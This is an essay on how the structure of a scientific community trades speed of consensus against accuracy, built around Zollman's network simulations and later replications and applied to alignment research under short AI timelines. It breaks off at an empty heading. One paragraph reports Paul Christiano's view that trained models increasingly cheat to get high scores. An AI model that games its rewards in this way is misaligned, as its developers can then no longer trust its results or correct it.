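# Speed versus accuracy of scientific consensus under short AI timelines

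## What is at stake when a field settles on an answer early or late?

A field has reached scientific consensus when nearly all its researchers act on the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Fields reach consensus at very different speeds, and philosophers who model scientific communities have found that the habits that help researchers agree quickly can also lead them to agree on a wrong answer. Such errors are tolerable in much of science, where a mistake might do some harm for ten years before somebody corrects it. They are less tolerable in a field that must have its answer by a certain date, as many people who work on AI safety think theirs must.

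Philosophers disagree about how much agreement amounts to a consensus. Boaz Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews the main positions. Aviezer Tucker counts an agreement as a consensus only if no expert dissents. Miller thinks this is too strict, since any large community will contain a few dissenters. Some scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, yet there is plainly a scientific consensus that it does. For Miller, it is enough that the field's institutions have adopted one view and the dissenting view has become marginal. The "nearly all" in the definition above follows Miller. The definition uses the word "act" because researchers' choices about what to test next determine what evidence the field will have next year, and two people who privately disagree may still run the same experiments.

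Researchers in a field need some agreement before they can work together, starting with a shared standard of evidence. BITSS's *Scientific consensus has gotten a bad reputation—and it doesn't deserve it*, a post from a group that promotes transparency in social science, repeats an example from the writer Timmer: biologists will accept a finding two standard deviations away from random noise, while physicists want five, and each threshold is only what the community has agreed to accept. Agreement also steers money and people towards some questions rather than others. Courts defer to it when rival experts contradict each other, and bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change exist largely to state it. None of this requires unanimity. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, whose work Miller discusses, warn that a public that insists on unanimity before acting sets too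 high a bar for science and may silence legitimate dissent.

### Agreeing too early and agreeing too late

A field reaches wrong consensus when it settles on an inferior answer and stops testing the better one. Philosophers usually illustrate this with peptic ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* recounts the standard version, in which some doctors from the nineteenth century on blamed excess stomach acid and others blamed bacteria, until the field dropped the bacterial hypothesis in the mid-twentieth century. For three decades researchers worked on antacids and surgery. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the major cause, and they later received a Nobel Prize for this work.

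One negative result seems to have had a large effect on ulcer research. According to *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, a medical review, some modest studies early in the twentieth century had found bent, rod-shaped bacteria in the stomachs of most ulcer patients, but enthusiasm for the research declined after an American investigation reported in 1954 found no bacteria in 1,180 stomach samples. Doctors could learn little about bacteria from work on acid, so they had few chances to discover the mistake. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* re-examines this standard account, and the real history may be less tidy. The account still gives a fair picture of how a wrong consensus looks like ordinary progress to the people who share it.

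Agreement is weaker evidence of truth than it appears. Miller cites John Beatty's point that a consensus on a theory may show only that researchers trust each other's results, not that anyone has tested the theory rigorously. Miriam Solomon goes further and holds that a consensus is justified only in the rare case where one theory has all the empirical success.

The opposite failure is to still be arguing when someone has to decide. Public health advisers faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Template for Rapid Iterative Consensus of Experts (TRICE)* argues that all existing ways of gaining expert consensus are slow, and offers an eight-stage procedure for emergencies. *A multi-stage approach to support timely health policy decisions during crisis* similarly offers a faster version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires and vote on statements. It warns that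 reaching a consensus does not produce new evidence, a limitation that applies to every such method. These procedures shorten the discussion, but they do not help when the field lacks a necessary experiment.

Some delays are also deliberate. Miller summarises work by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who argue that politically motivated outsiders manufactured much of the controversy over climate change, partly by demanding more scrutiny no matter how strong the evidence became.

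Solomon's study of the consensus conferences once run by the US National Institutes of Health suggests how hard it is to get the timing right. She argues that a conference is premature if held before the evidence is sufficient and redundant if held after the evidence has become clear. It is useful only in the period between, which the Institutes usually missed. Other philosophers defend the conferences, arguing that they answer practical questions that ordinary research never raises. Solomon's window is still a useful idea, but a field may not be able to wait for it.

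### Alignment research and its deadline

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Here, an approach is one line of alignment research with its own assumptions and methods. There are many approaches, and the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, organizes about 800 links. Four examples give an idea of the variety.

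- Learning from human feedback, one of several ways of teaching a model human goals in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, and it is a key part of what made ChatGPT possible.
- Scalable oversight, from the same taxonomy, is the search for ways to keep a system aligned on tasks where people cannot directly check its work.
- Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and the practical branch described in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* entry uses this to build monitoring tools that might detect hidden goals.
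- Theoretical work, such as that of the Alignment Research Center, aims at a fallback in case today's methods fail completely.

The assumptions behind a method matter as much as the method itself. Steering, for example, alters a model's internal representations while it runs and leaves its trained weights unchanged. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* entry lists many assumptions behind steering, including that deception is hard for a model that has had no practice at it and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. If these are false, steering may work in the laboratory but fail in real use.

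Alignment researchers have not reached a consensus on whether existing methods will generalise. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* reports that some expect them to, which would let developers reach alignment step by step. Others think these methods produce only superficial good behaviour, which will erode under deliberate subversion or strong enough training.

A field may not have long to settle on an answer before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, vary widely, and the best give probabilities over a range of dates because nobody can name the year. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades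 away. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that transformative events may be only months away.

Advanced AI may arrive before the research is done. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces a series of lectures by Paul Christiano, who co-invented learning from human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center. Christiano expects AI progress to become much faster within a year or two, as AI systems do more of the AI research. He also thinks that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the available remedies. Even if his forecast is doubtful, a moderate chance that AI arrives before the research is done is enough to create a problem.

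A deadline is the date after which a correct answer comes too late to use. For alignment research, it is probably somewhat earlier than the arrival of transformative AI, because developers need time to build a method into their systems after learning that it is the right one. Because timelines are uncertain, the deadline is too, and researchers have to plan for several possible dates. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a missed deadline in the title of his opinion essay for *Time*, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. In it, he puts the chance that "we all die" from the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though many people would give a lower figure.

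### Four researchers and one new treatment

The tension between speed and accuracy is easiest to see in a very small community. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, describes four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who study a disease that already has a familiar treatment. A new treatment appears, which may be better or worse. The researchers give the new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better, and each works with the treatment she thinks is best. So C and D try the new treatment, while A and B stay with the old one, from which they learn nothing about the new one.

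Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but that C and D both get discouraging results. All four agree on how much such a result should count: it has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each researcher now revises her opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence:

P(better | result) = P(better) × P(result | better) ÷ [P(better) × P(result | better) + P(worse) × P(result | worse)]

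D is the most optimistic, with an initial probability of 0.66 that the new treatment is better. Two discouraging results together have a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, her probability that it is better falls to (0.66 × 0.16) / (0.66 × 0.16 + 0.34 × 0.36) = 0.1056 / 0.2280 ≈ 0.46. She now thinks the old treatment is more likely to be better and goes back to it. The others started out less hopeful and end up lower still.

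| Researcher | Before | Treatment she tries | After both results | After only her own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Nobody now thinks the new treatment is more likely than not to be better, so nobody tries it again, and without new trials nothing can change their minds. The field permanently abandons the better treatment, which happens with probability 0.16 in the first round alone.

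The last column of the table gives the opinions the researchers would have held if none of them had heard the others' results. C would have given up anyway. D would have stayed at about 0.56 and run a second trial, which might have corrected the first. (Zollman prints 0.5621 for this figure; the arithmetic gives 0.564, and nothing turns on the difference.)

No one in the story reasons badly. Given both results, 0.46 is the right opinion for D to hold, and she is better informed than she would be with 0.56. The damage comes from two features of the situation that Zollman points out. Researchers get evidence only about the treatments they choose to try, and trials of the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one. If either feature were absent, the field could give up on the new treatment and still learn later that it had been wrong.

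Isolation also has drawbacks, which appear if we extend Zollman's calculation by one round. Assume that every trial comes out either encouraging or discouraging, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 as before. If the new treatment is better, the probability that the group has wrongly abandoned it by the end of the second round is about 0.25 if the group shares everything and about 0.06 if it shares nothing. But if the new treatment is worse, the probability that the group has rightly dropped it by then is about 0.55 with sharing and only about 0.22 without, and patients keep receiving it until the group drops it. In the isolated group, A and B also never hear about the new treatment's results and so never change their minds, which means the four would never reach a consensus even if C and D became certain that the new treatment was better.

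Total silence is an extreme case. Zollman's simulations compare communities that share results to different degrees, and the better connected ones tend to finish sooner but go wrong more often. He declines to say whether speed or accuracy matters more in general. He would limit how much researchers see of each other's results when the right answer is critical however long it takes, and connect them more closely when speed matters more than correctness. Alignment research doesn't fit either case well, because if the more worried forecasts are anywhere near right, a wrong answer could be disastrous and a late one useless. This leaves open how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed when time is short.

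## Why do well-connected communities agree sooner but err more often?

Zollman chose the opinions and results of his four researchers to produce a bad outcome, so the example doesn't show how often sharing does harm or how much time a community loses by sharing less. To find out, he took a model from economics that he could run thousands of times with different opinions and different random results. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal (1996) had used it in *Learning from Neighbors* to study how people choose between options of uncertain value when they can see how their neighbours fare, as farmers do when a new crop appears.

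### The bandit problem

Their model is a kind of bandit problem, a repeated choice among options of unknown quality where only the options tried yield evidence. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler with two machines wants to play the one that pays better, but he can learn which one that is only by playing both. Each coin he puts into the machine that looks worse is probably wasted, but if he never puts one in, he may stay with the wrong machine.

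Statisticians studied the problem in the 1950s with medical trials in mind. A doctor who wanted only reliable knowledge would split her patients evenly between two treatments, whereas one who wanted only to cure today's patients would give nearly all of them whichever treatment seemed better so far. *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on Zollman's work, extends the comparison to research methods. A biologist who studies animal behaviour might use population genetics or game theory, and she learns how useful each is by using it. The comparison is imperfect because a slot machine pays at a fixed rate, while a new method often becomes more productive as researchers get used to it and then less productive as the easy applications run out.

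In Zollman's version, the four researchers choose between an old treatment, which they all know succeeds half the time, and a new one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), which re-ran his simulations, gives the new treatment's probability of success as 0.501 if it is better than the old one and 0.499 if it is worse.

1. Each researcher has a probability that the new treatment is the better one. At the start this is a random number between 0 and 1.
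2. She gives a batch of patients whichever treatment she now thinks better.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours, meaning the researchers with whom she has a link.
4. She revises her probability by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Suppose that a researcher gives the new treatment a probability μ of being better, and that she and her neighbours have just tried it on n patients, of whom s recovered. Because the two possible success rates are mirror images of each other around one half, Bayes' rule simplifies to:

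new μ = μ ÷ [μ + (1 − μ) × (0.499 ÷ 0.501)^(2s − n)]

The exponent 2s − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Results from the old treatment do not appear in the formula because they carry no information about the new one.

These steps are very small, and luck easily outweighs them. With batches of 1,000 patients, the size Zollman used in a later version, about 46% of batches will contain more failures than successes even if the new treatment is better. A slightly unlucky batch with 480 successes lowers a researcher's confidence that the new treatment is better from 0.51 to 0.47, and she goes back to the old one. A colleague who starts at 0.66 drops to 0.62 and continues with the new treatment. But if five equally bad batches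 reach her in the same round, she also falls to 0.47.

Bala and Goyal simplify their agents in two ways, and Zollman does the same. The agents are short-sighted, so they always take the option that looks best now and never try the other just to learn about it. They also learn only from their neighbours' results, not their neighbours' choices, so a researcher who sees a colleague persist with the new treatment does not wonder what the colleague knows. Bala and Goyal made these simplifications mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. Zollman thinks short-sightedness is fairly realistic, because scientists earn jobs and grants for current successes and would each rather leave unpromising experiments to somebody else.

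Zollman reports that every community he simulated ended in one of two states. Either every researcher had gone back to the old treatment for good, or every researcher believed in the new treatment with a probability above 0.9999.

### The royal family

Bala and Goyal wanted to know when a community can be sure of finding the better option. A finite community never can, because a long enough run of failures would discourage even its most hopeful member, and there is always some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that everyone has such a run at the same time. They therefore studied infinite populations.

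Bala and Goyal analyse an endless row of people, each of whom sees her own results and those of the person on either side of her. They prove that if enough of these people start out hopeful about the new option, the whole row ends up with the better option with probability 1. To show this, they pick out hopeful people who stand far enough apart that no two share a neighbour. Each has some chance λ of never seeing enough failures to discourage her. Since no two of them see the same results, their chances are independent, and the probability that all m of them give up is at most (1 − λ)^m. If λ is 0.3, this is about 3% for ten people and less than 0.1% for twenty. With infinitely many people it is zero, so somebody keeps trying the new option forever. Her neighbours see her results, their neighbours see theirs, and Bala and Goyal show that in a connected community nobody can do worse than the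 others indefinitely.

Now suppose everyone in the row can also see five additional people, whom Bala and Goyal call the royal family. Each person makes one trial per round, and everyone starts out very slightly in favour of the new option, so they all try it in the first round. If all five royals happen to fail, each person sees five failures and at most three successes, her own and those of the people beside her. Those two or more extra failures are enough to push her confidence in the new option below one half. From the second round on, everyone takes the old option.

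With a success rate of 0.501, the probability that all five royals fail is 0.499^5, or about 3%. The same thing can happen when the new option is much better. With a success rate of 0.6, everyone abandons it if their starting beliefs lie between 0.5 and 0.69 and all five royals fail. The probability that all five fail is then 0.4^5, or about 1%. An infinite number of people have just tried the better option, and their pooled results would settle the question. But each person saw at most eight results, five of which were the same for everybody.

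Bala and Goyal also showed that a community with a royal family still finds the better option if, for every degree of confidence short of certainty, somebody in the population is more confident than that. Such a community needs a few people whom almost no amount of bad news can discourage, an idea that reappears in Zollman's later work.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that highly visible people can keep a group in error. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues gave each subject a private clue, asked for a guess, and then let subjects see their neighbours' guesses and revise their own. Groups with a royal family, a few highly visible members, were more likely to sustain an incorrect consensus. The experiment tests only part of the theory, because the subjects received their clues whatever they guessed, whereas Bala and Goyal's agents can cut off their own supply of evidence.

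### The cycle, the wheel and the complete network

Adding a royal family to the row gives people more links and makes some people far more influential than others. Zollman wanted to know which of these changes makes communities err more often, and whether the result holds in communities of realistic size. He compared three networks. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results. A wheel is a cycle in which one member has a link to everybody, like a royal family of one. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results.

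The table compares these networks when each has six members. Density is the share of possible links that exist, and six people can have at most 15 links. The last column assumes that everyone is trying the new treatment.

| Network of six | Links | Density | Batches each member sees per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5 | 0.33 | 3 (2 at the ends) |
| Cycle | 6 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Wheel | 10 | 0.67 | 4 (6 at the hub) |
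| Complete | 15 | 1.00 | 6 |

Zollman made the new treatment the better one, gave the researchers random starting beliefs, and ran each network 10,000 times at each of several sizes up to ten members. At every size, the cycle reached the right consensus most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Members of the complete network all have equal influence, so unequal influence cannot be the main cause of its errors. Rosenstock and colleagues later named the gap between the cycle and the complete network the Zollman effect, and found that it appears only when the problem is hard and the community is small.

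The networks ranked in the reverse order for speed. Complete networks finished soonest and got faster as they grew, while cycles and wheels got slower. Much of the difference comes from how many batches of results each researcher sees per round. A researcher who starts out undecided needs about 2,300 more successes than failures to reach a credence of 0.9999. If the new treatment is better, a batch of 1,000 patients yields on average two more successes than failures, so she needs about 1,150 batches. Six researchers who share everything can collect these in about 190 rounds. A member of a cycle sees at most three batches a round and needs about 380 rounds, or more if her neighbours are slow to try the new treatment. Adding members to a complete network gives everyone more evidence per round, but in a larger cycle each member still sees at most three batches and news has further to travel.

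Three networks are a small sample, so Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six members, again 10,000 times each. Among networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. The only other measure that significantly improved the prediction was the clustering coefficient, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Less clustered networks did better. How unequally links were spread among members made no difference.

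Four of the five most accurate six-member networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the community in two. The five fastest had every possible link or were missing no more than three. In Zollman's plot of all the six-member networks, accuracy ranged from about 0.8 to 0.9 and average time from about 200 to 1,400 rounds. Some small gains in accuracy came with large increases in time.

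### How bad luck spreads

Zollman attributes this to the greater "inertia" of sparse networks. He ran a complete network of six researchers and the most accurate network of six 100 times each. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in the complete network as in the other. When only one researcher was still trying the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

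The comparison of lone researchers is more revealing because only one person in each network is producing evidence, so the complete network isn't receiving more bad news in that round. Its last supporter must already have been closer to giving up. Zollman infers that beliefs in the complete network are closer to one half because every member has seen the same disappointing results. In a sparse network, a lone supporter may have had good results of her own and not heard about failures elsewhere in the community. She can keep going until better evidence comes in, and her neighbours can then learn from her.

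The complete network is simple enough that one can work out its failure rate by hand. All its members see the same results, so their beliefs rise and fall together and the most optimistic member is always the last to give up. The community fails when she does. Suppose she starts at 0.9, which puts the odds against the new treatment at 0.1 to 0.9, or 1/9. If the new treatment really is better, these odds will on average neither rise nor fall from one batch to the next. She gives up if they ever reach 1. They can do so with probability at most 1/9, since otherwise their average would have gone up. (By the same reasoning a researcher who has reached 0.9999 has at most about one chance in 10,000 of ever falling back to one half, so Zollman can safely stop the simulation there.)

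Averaged over random starting beliefs, a complete network of six should succeed about 81% of the time. If six researchers never communicate, each has about a 31% chance of staying with the new treatment for good, because half start out as pessimists and never try it, and nearly four in ten of the optimists give it up at some point. The probability that at least one of the six stays with it is about 89%. Both figures should be slightly higher in a simulation, because beliefs move in jumps, but they are close to the two ends of the range that Zollman found. His best networks seem to keep most of the protection that isolation would give, and they also let whoever persists persuade the others.

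The same calculation suggests why dense connections reduce accuracy less in larger groups. A complete network of N members with random starting beliefs fails with a probability of roughly 1 ÷ (N − 1), which is 11% for ten members and 2% for fifty, because a large group almost always contains somebody optimistic enough to persist after poor early results. In a large group, a sparse network can therefore improve accuracy only slightly, while its disadvantage in speed keeps growing with size. Zollman noticed that larger networks might gain a lot of speed for a small loss of accuracy.

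Sparse links protect a community only against rejecting a new treatment that is better than the old one, which is the case all these simulations assume. Zollman points out that when the old treatment is better, every network eventually settles on it, because anyone who tries the new one keeps producing evidence against it until she stops. Links then affect only how long this takes. So a community that doesn't know which treatment is better can expect sparse links to slow agreement either way, but to improve accuracy only if the new one is better.

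### Stubbornness and transient diversity

If the trouble comes from researchers giving up too easily, a community might do as well by making them harder to persuade. In 2010 Zollman tested this with a more general model. Either treatment may have any success rate from 0 to 1, so researchers no longer choose between two known possibilities. A researcher represents her opinion of each treatment by a curve called a beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, work like counts of successes and failures she has already seen. Her best estimate of the success rate is α ÷ (α + β), and after s successes in n new trials it becomes (α + s) ÷ (α + β + n).

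Large values of α and β make a researcher stubborn. Suppose two researchers both start with an estimate of 0.5, one with α and β equal to 2 and the other with both equal to 3,000. After each sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials, the first estimates 0.480 and the second 0.497.

According to Rosenstock and colleagues, Zollman first drew α and β at random between 0 and 4, which makes everyone very open-minded, and ran each community for 10,000 rounds. Each batch had 1,000 trials, and the true success rates were 0.5 and 0.499. A community succeeded if all its members had settled on the better treatment by the end. The earlier result held up. The cycle did best, followed by the wheel, and the complete network did worst. Among all networks of up to six members, denser ones were less reliable on average.

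He then took networks of seven researchers and raised the upper limit on α and β. Results changed little up to a limit of 1,000. At around 3,000 the three networks did about equally well, though slightly worse than the cycle had done with open-minded researchers. Beyond that the order reversed, and with very stubborn researchers the complete network was by far the best of the three. Its members no longer dropped a good treatment after a few bad batches, and because they shared all their results, they had enough evidence to change their minds eventually.

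The cycle and the wheel got worse as the researchers became more stubborn, mostly because many of these communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Stubborn researchers need a lot of evidence to change their minds. Suppose one starts with α = 1,000 and β = 6,000 for a treatment that really succeeds half the time. She thinks it succeeds about 14% of the time, and she needs roughly 2,500 batches of results to bring her estimate within 0.001 of the truth, which is the size of the difference between the two treatments. If seven researchers try it and share their results, she sees that many batches in about 360 rounds. If she belongs to a cycle and only one neighbour is trying it, she needs 2,500 rounds, and her estimate of the other treatment may also be slow to correct.

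Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that researchers try different options for long enough to find the best one and then settle on it. *Communication and Diversity* applies this to the ulcer case. Zollman argues that researchers might have found the bacterial cause sooner if either the 1954 study had spread more slowly or a few of them had been more dogmatic. If both had been true, he thinks the field might still be arguing.

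Some philosophers had already worried about how a community can keep pursuing enough different theories when all its members can see which one looks best. Philip Kitcher answered that rewards maintain this variety, because a scientist may take up an unpopular theory in the hope of a bigger prize if it turns out to be right. Zollman objects that this requires some scientists to work on theories they think are false. In his own model, scientists all work on the theory they believe is best, and variety survives because they have seen different evidence.

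What is reasonable for a researcher can still differ from what is good for her community. The slides suggest that this may be partly because Zollman judges the two by different standards. He judges each researcher by whether she makes the best choice given her evidence, and the community by whether it eventually finds the right answer, and there is no reason to expect the two standards to agree. But the slides also report later work, by Zollman among others, in which what is reasonable for the individual can still differ from what is good for the group when roughly the same standard applies to both.

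### What the extra accuracy costs

In Zollman's first model, a community of six reaches the wrong consensus about 20% of the time in the densest networks and about 10% of the time in the sparsest, but the sparsest may take up to seven times as long to agree. These figures apply when the new treatment is better than the old one. If only one new treatment in ten is better, the sparsest networks avoid about one wrong consensus for every hundred treatments considered, compared with the densest, and take longer to drop the ninety that are not better.

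Whether the extra speed is worth the extra errors depends on things outside the model, such as how much harm a wrong consensus does and whether the community needs an answer by a deadline. Zollman adds that well-connected groups are the better choice when the community's initial estimates are probably close to the truth, because there is less reason to protect minority opinions. In a later survey, Zollman (2025, *Beliefs and Social Networks*) extends the point to other ways of keeping a community diverse, such as strong initial opinions or a habit of ignoring certain colleagues. All of them slow down consensus, and some also tend to leave the community polarised. He thinks whether they are worth it still depends on the problem the community is trying to solve.

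## How far does the finding hold outside the original model?

The two treatments in Zollman's simulations differ in success rate by only 0.001, so a doctor who switched a thousand patients from the worse treatment to the better one could expect one more to recover. Zollman did not think the size of this difference mattered much. In a footnote to his 2007 paper, which Rosenstock and colleagues quote, he wrote that under other settings "the relationship between the three networks remains the same". In 2010 he repeated that a larger difference would change the size of the cycle's advantage but not the ranking of the networks.

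Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with success rates for the better treatment from 0.501 to 0.7, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials a round, and communities of 4 to 100 researchers. They compared the cycle with the complete network and ran each setting at least 10,000 times. They also tried a smaller range of settings in Zollman's 2010 model and got similar results.

### Where the effect fades

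In a community of ten with batches of 1,000, the cycle's advantage shrinks quickly as the better treatment's success rate rises. At 0.51, the cycle finds the better treatment less than two percentage points more often than the complete network does, and at 0.525 and above the difference is zero. The middle columns of the table, which follow from Bayes' rule and the binomial distribution, help explain why.

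| Success rate of better treatment | Batches of 1,000 with more failures than successes | Factor by which an average batch multiplies the odds in its favour | Cycle's advantage over complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 1.008 | largest of the three |
| 0.51 | 25% | 2.2 | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | about 150 | none |

At 0.525, a single average batch raises an undecided researcher's confidence above 99%. Bad batches are rare, and the good ones soon outweigh them.

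The averaging argument in the previous section implies that a researcher who starts at 0.9 has at most a 1/9 chance of giving up, which equals her starting odds against the new treatment. The true chance comes close to that limit only if her opinion falls to one half in tiny steps. When each round can move her opinion a long way, it is usually well below one half by the time she gives up. If the odds against the new treatment average 3 to 1 at that point, her chance of ever giving up is at most 1/27. A complete network then makes few mistakes, so there are few for sparse links to prevent.

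Smaller batches bring the effect back. With a success rate of 0.51, Rosenstock and colleagues found a wider gap between the networks when each researcher ran fewer trials per round. A researcher needs about the same total evidence with smaller batches, but she reconsiders more often while collecting it. In a cycle, where she sees her own results and those of two neighbors, she gets 1,200 results in 20 rounds if each batch has 20 trials, and in four rounds if each has 100. (Rosenstock and colleagues print 12 rounds for the second case, apparently a slip.) With 20 rounds, she has many more chances to give up on the better option during a short run of bad luck.

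Sparse links also matter less in larger communities. With the original success rate of 0.501 and 100 researchers, the complete network reached the right consensus in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network's error rate is close to the 1% given by the rough formula 1 ÷ (N − 1). The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long as the complete network's 20, and avoided one wrong consensus in roughly every 114 runs.

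Zollman's footnote may still be strictly true. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network beat the cycle, and they allow that the cycle may keep an advantage too small for them to detect. Ten thousand runs can't reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a point. But a community deciding how much to share would hardly slow itself down for an advantage that small.

Rosenstock and colleagues found no effect in most of the settings they tried. As they note, nobody knows how often real research resembles each setting, so this doesn't show that the effect is absent from most of science. The hard settings may also matter more than their share of the total suggests. Researchers settle easy questions and move on, so the questions that occupy a field for years are disproportionately hard.

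Zollman's effect is strongest where a mistake seems to matter least. If two treatments differ by one patient in a thousand, choosing the worse one does little harm. But noisy evidence can also make options hard to tell apart, even when the choice matters a lot. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) built a model in which payoff and noise vary separately, and Rosenstock and colleagues reran that too. The worse option always yields 0. The better one yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so the average of a batch of 50 tries falls below zero about one time in five.

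The eight researchers in this model sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle does better when they do so 5% of the time, but the complete network does better at 35%, presumably because the researchers' own exploration keeps both options under test and the extra links just bring more evidence. Both advantages shrank when Rosenstock and colleagues made the better option easier to recognise by raising its average payoff to as much as 4 and cutting the standard deviation to 3. In these models, then, how researchers are connected noticeably helps or hurts mainly when learning is difficult.

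Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to recommend less sharing precisely when good data are scarce. They would rather have researchers who keep testing options that look unpromising, or stricter standards for how much data is needed to reach a conclusion, because both let everyone use all the available evidence.

### Changing what the model assumes about science

Changing the numbers in Zollman's model does not change its assumptions about how research works. Besides the fixed success rates already mentioned, two of these assumptions are doubtful. The model's researchers only add a colleague's results to their own, whereas real researchers may find mistakes in them. They also switch as soon as the other option looks better by any margin, but few scientists would abandon years of work because a rival approach looks slightly better.

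Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed how Zollman's 2010 model represents the success of rival theories, the interaction between scientists, and how scientists judge what to work on. Results varied greatly with the conditions. Frey and Šešelja concluded that whether and how much connectedness affects a community's efficiency is "a highly context-dependent matter". Šešelja (2022) adds in a later review of such models, *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, that Zollman's results fail to appear under some changed assumptions, both in her work with Frey and in a separate model by Borg and colleagues (2019).

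The result is more fragile than the first papers suggested. This is less worrying because a quite different kind of model produces it too, not just bandit models.

### Searching for a needle in a haystack

*Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2013) models scientists searching a continuous range of hypotheses for the best one, such as the most effective dose of a drug. Each possible dose is a point on a line, and the height above that point shows how well the dose works. Most of the line lies under a broad hump that peaks at 0.85. Elsewhere there is a narrow spike that reaches 0.95, which the scientists must find.

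Fifty scientists start at random doses. Each sees how well her own dose and her contacts' doses work. If a contact's dose works better than hers, she moves about halfway towards the best one, landing slightly off target. The community succeeds if anybody reaches the part of the spike that stands above the hump, because the others will eventually follow.

Grim and colleagues measure how hard such a question is by its "fiendishness", the probability that climbing uphill from the highest of N randomly chosen points on the line would not lead to the best peak. In their simulations, an exponent z controls fiendishness, and a larger z makes the spike thinner. They placed the spike to one side of the line, then in the centre, and finally on a line whose ends join up so that it has no centre. They ran each network 1,000 times at each level of difficulty.

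| Position of spike | z | Ring succeeds | Complete network succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| To one side | 2 | over 70% | a little over 20% |
| To one side | 3 | 60% | 18% |
| Centre | 2 | over 95% | a little over 25% |
| Line with joined ends | 1 | about 80% | 48% |
| Line with joined ends | 1.5 | about 60% | about 32% |

Their ring is what Zollman calls a cycle. These gaps are several times larger than the roughly ten points in Zollman's simulations. Bad luck with data can't explain them, since every scientist sees exactly how good a dose is. The complete network fails because everyone moves to the same promising dose at once.

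Members of the complete network explore little. With z at 2, the part of the spike that is higher than the hump covers only about 0.54% of the line, so the probability that at least one of fifty random starting points falls there is 1 − (1 − 0.0054)^50, or about 24%. With z at 3 it is about 17%. The complete network's success rates are nearly the same, so fifty scientists who share everything find the spike about as often as they would if each guessed once and stopped. Members of a ring follow different neighbours in different directions and cross much more of the line.

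The ring also took longest to agree and the complete network was fastest, as in Zollman's simulations. Two very different models produce the same tradeoff, which is stronger evidence for it than more runs of the original model would be.

The landscape results also show that sparse links do not always help more as questions get harder. The gap between networks narrowed at high difficulty because the ring began to miss the spike too. Together with the fading effect on easy bandit problems, this suggests that sparse links help most on questions that are hard but still within the community's reach.

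The best network depends on where the spike is as well as on how difficult the question is. Moving the spike to the centre leaves its fiendishness unchanged, but scientists who jump from one side of the line towards the other now tend to land near the spike. This reversed the ranking of some networks. A hub, where everyone communicates through one central person, beat a square lattice when the spike was off-centre but lost to it when the spike was in the middle. A field therefore could not work out how best to organise itself from the difficulty of its question alone.

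Grim and colleagues also simulated communities of 1,000. They first linked each member to its ten nearest neighbors, then rewired the links at random to different degrees. At a z of 2.5, every one of these networks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The time to consensus closely followed the average number of steps between two members, but accuracy didn't follow either that distance or the amount of clustering. Because success rates were so high, accuracy had little room to vary, so this is weak evidence against Zollman's finding that clustering matters in communities of six.

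### Did ulcer researchers share too much?

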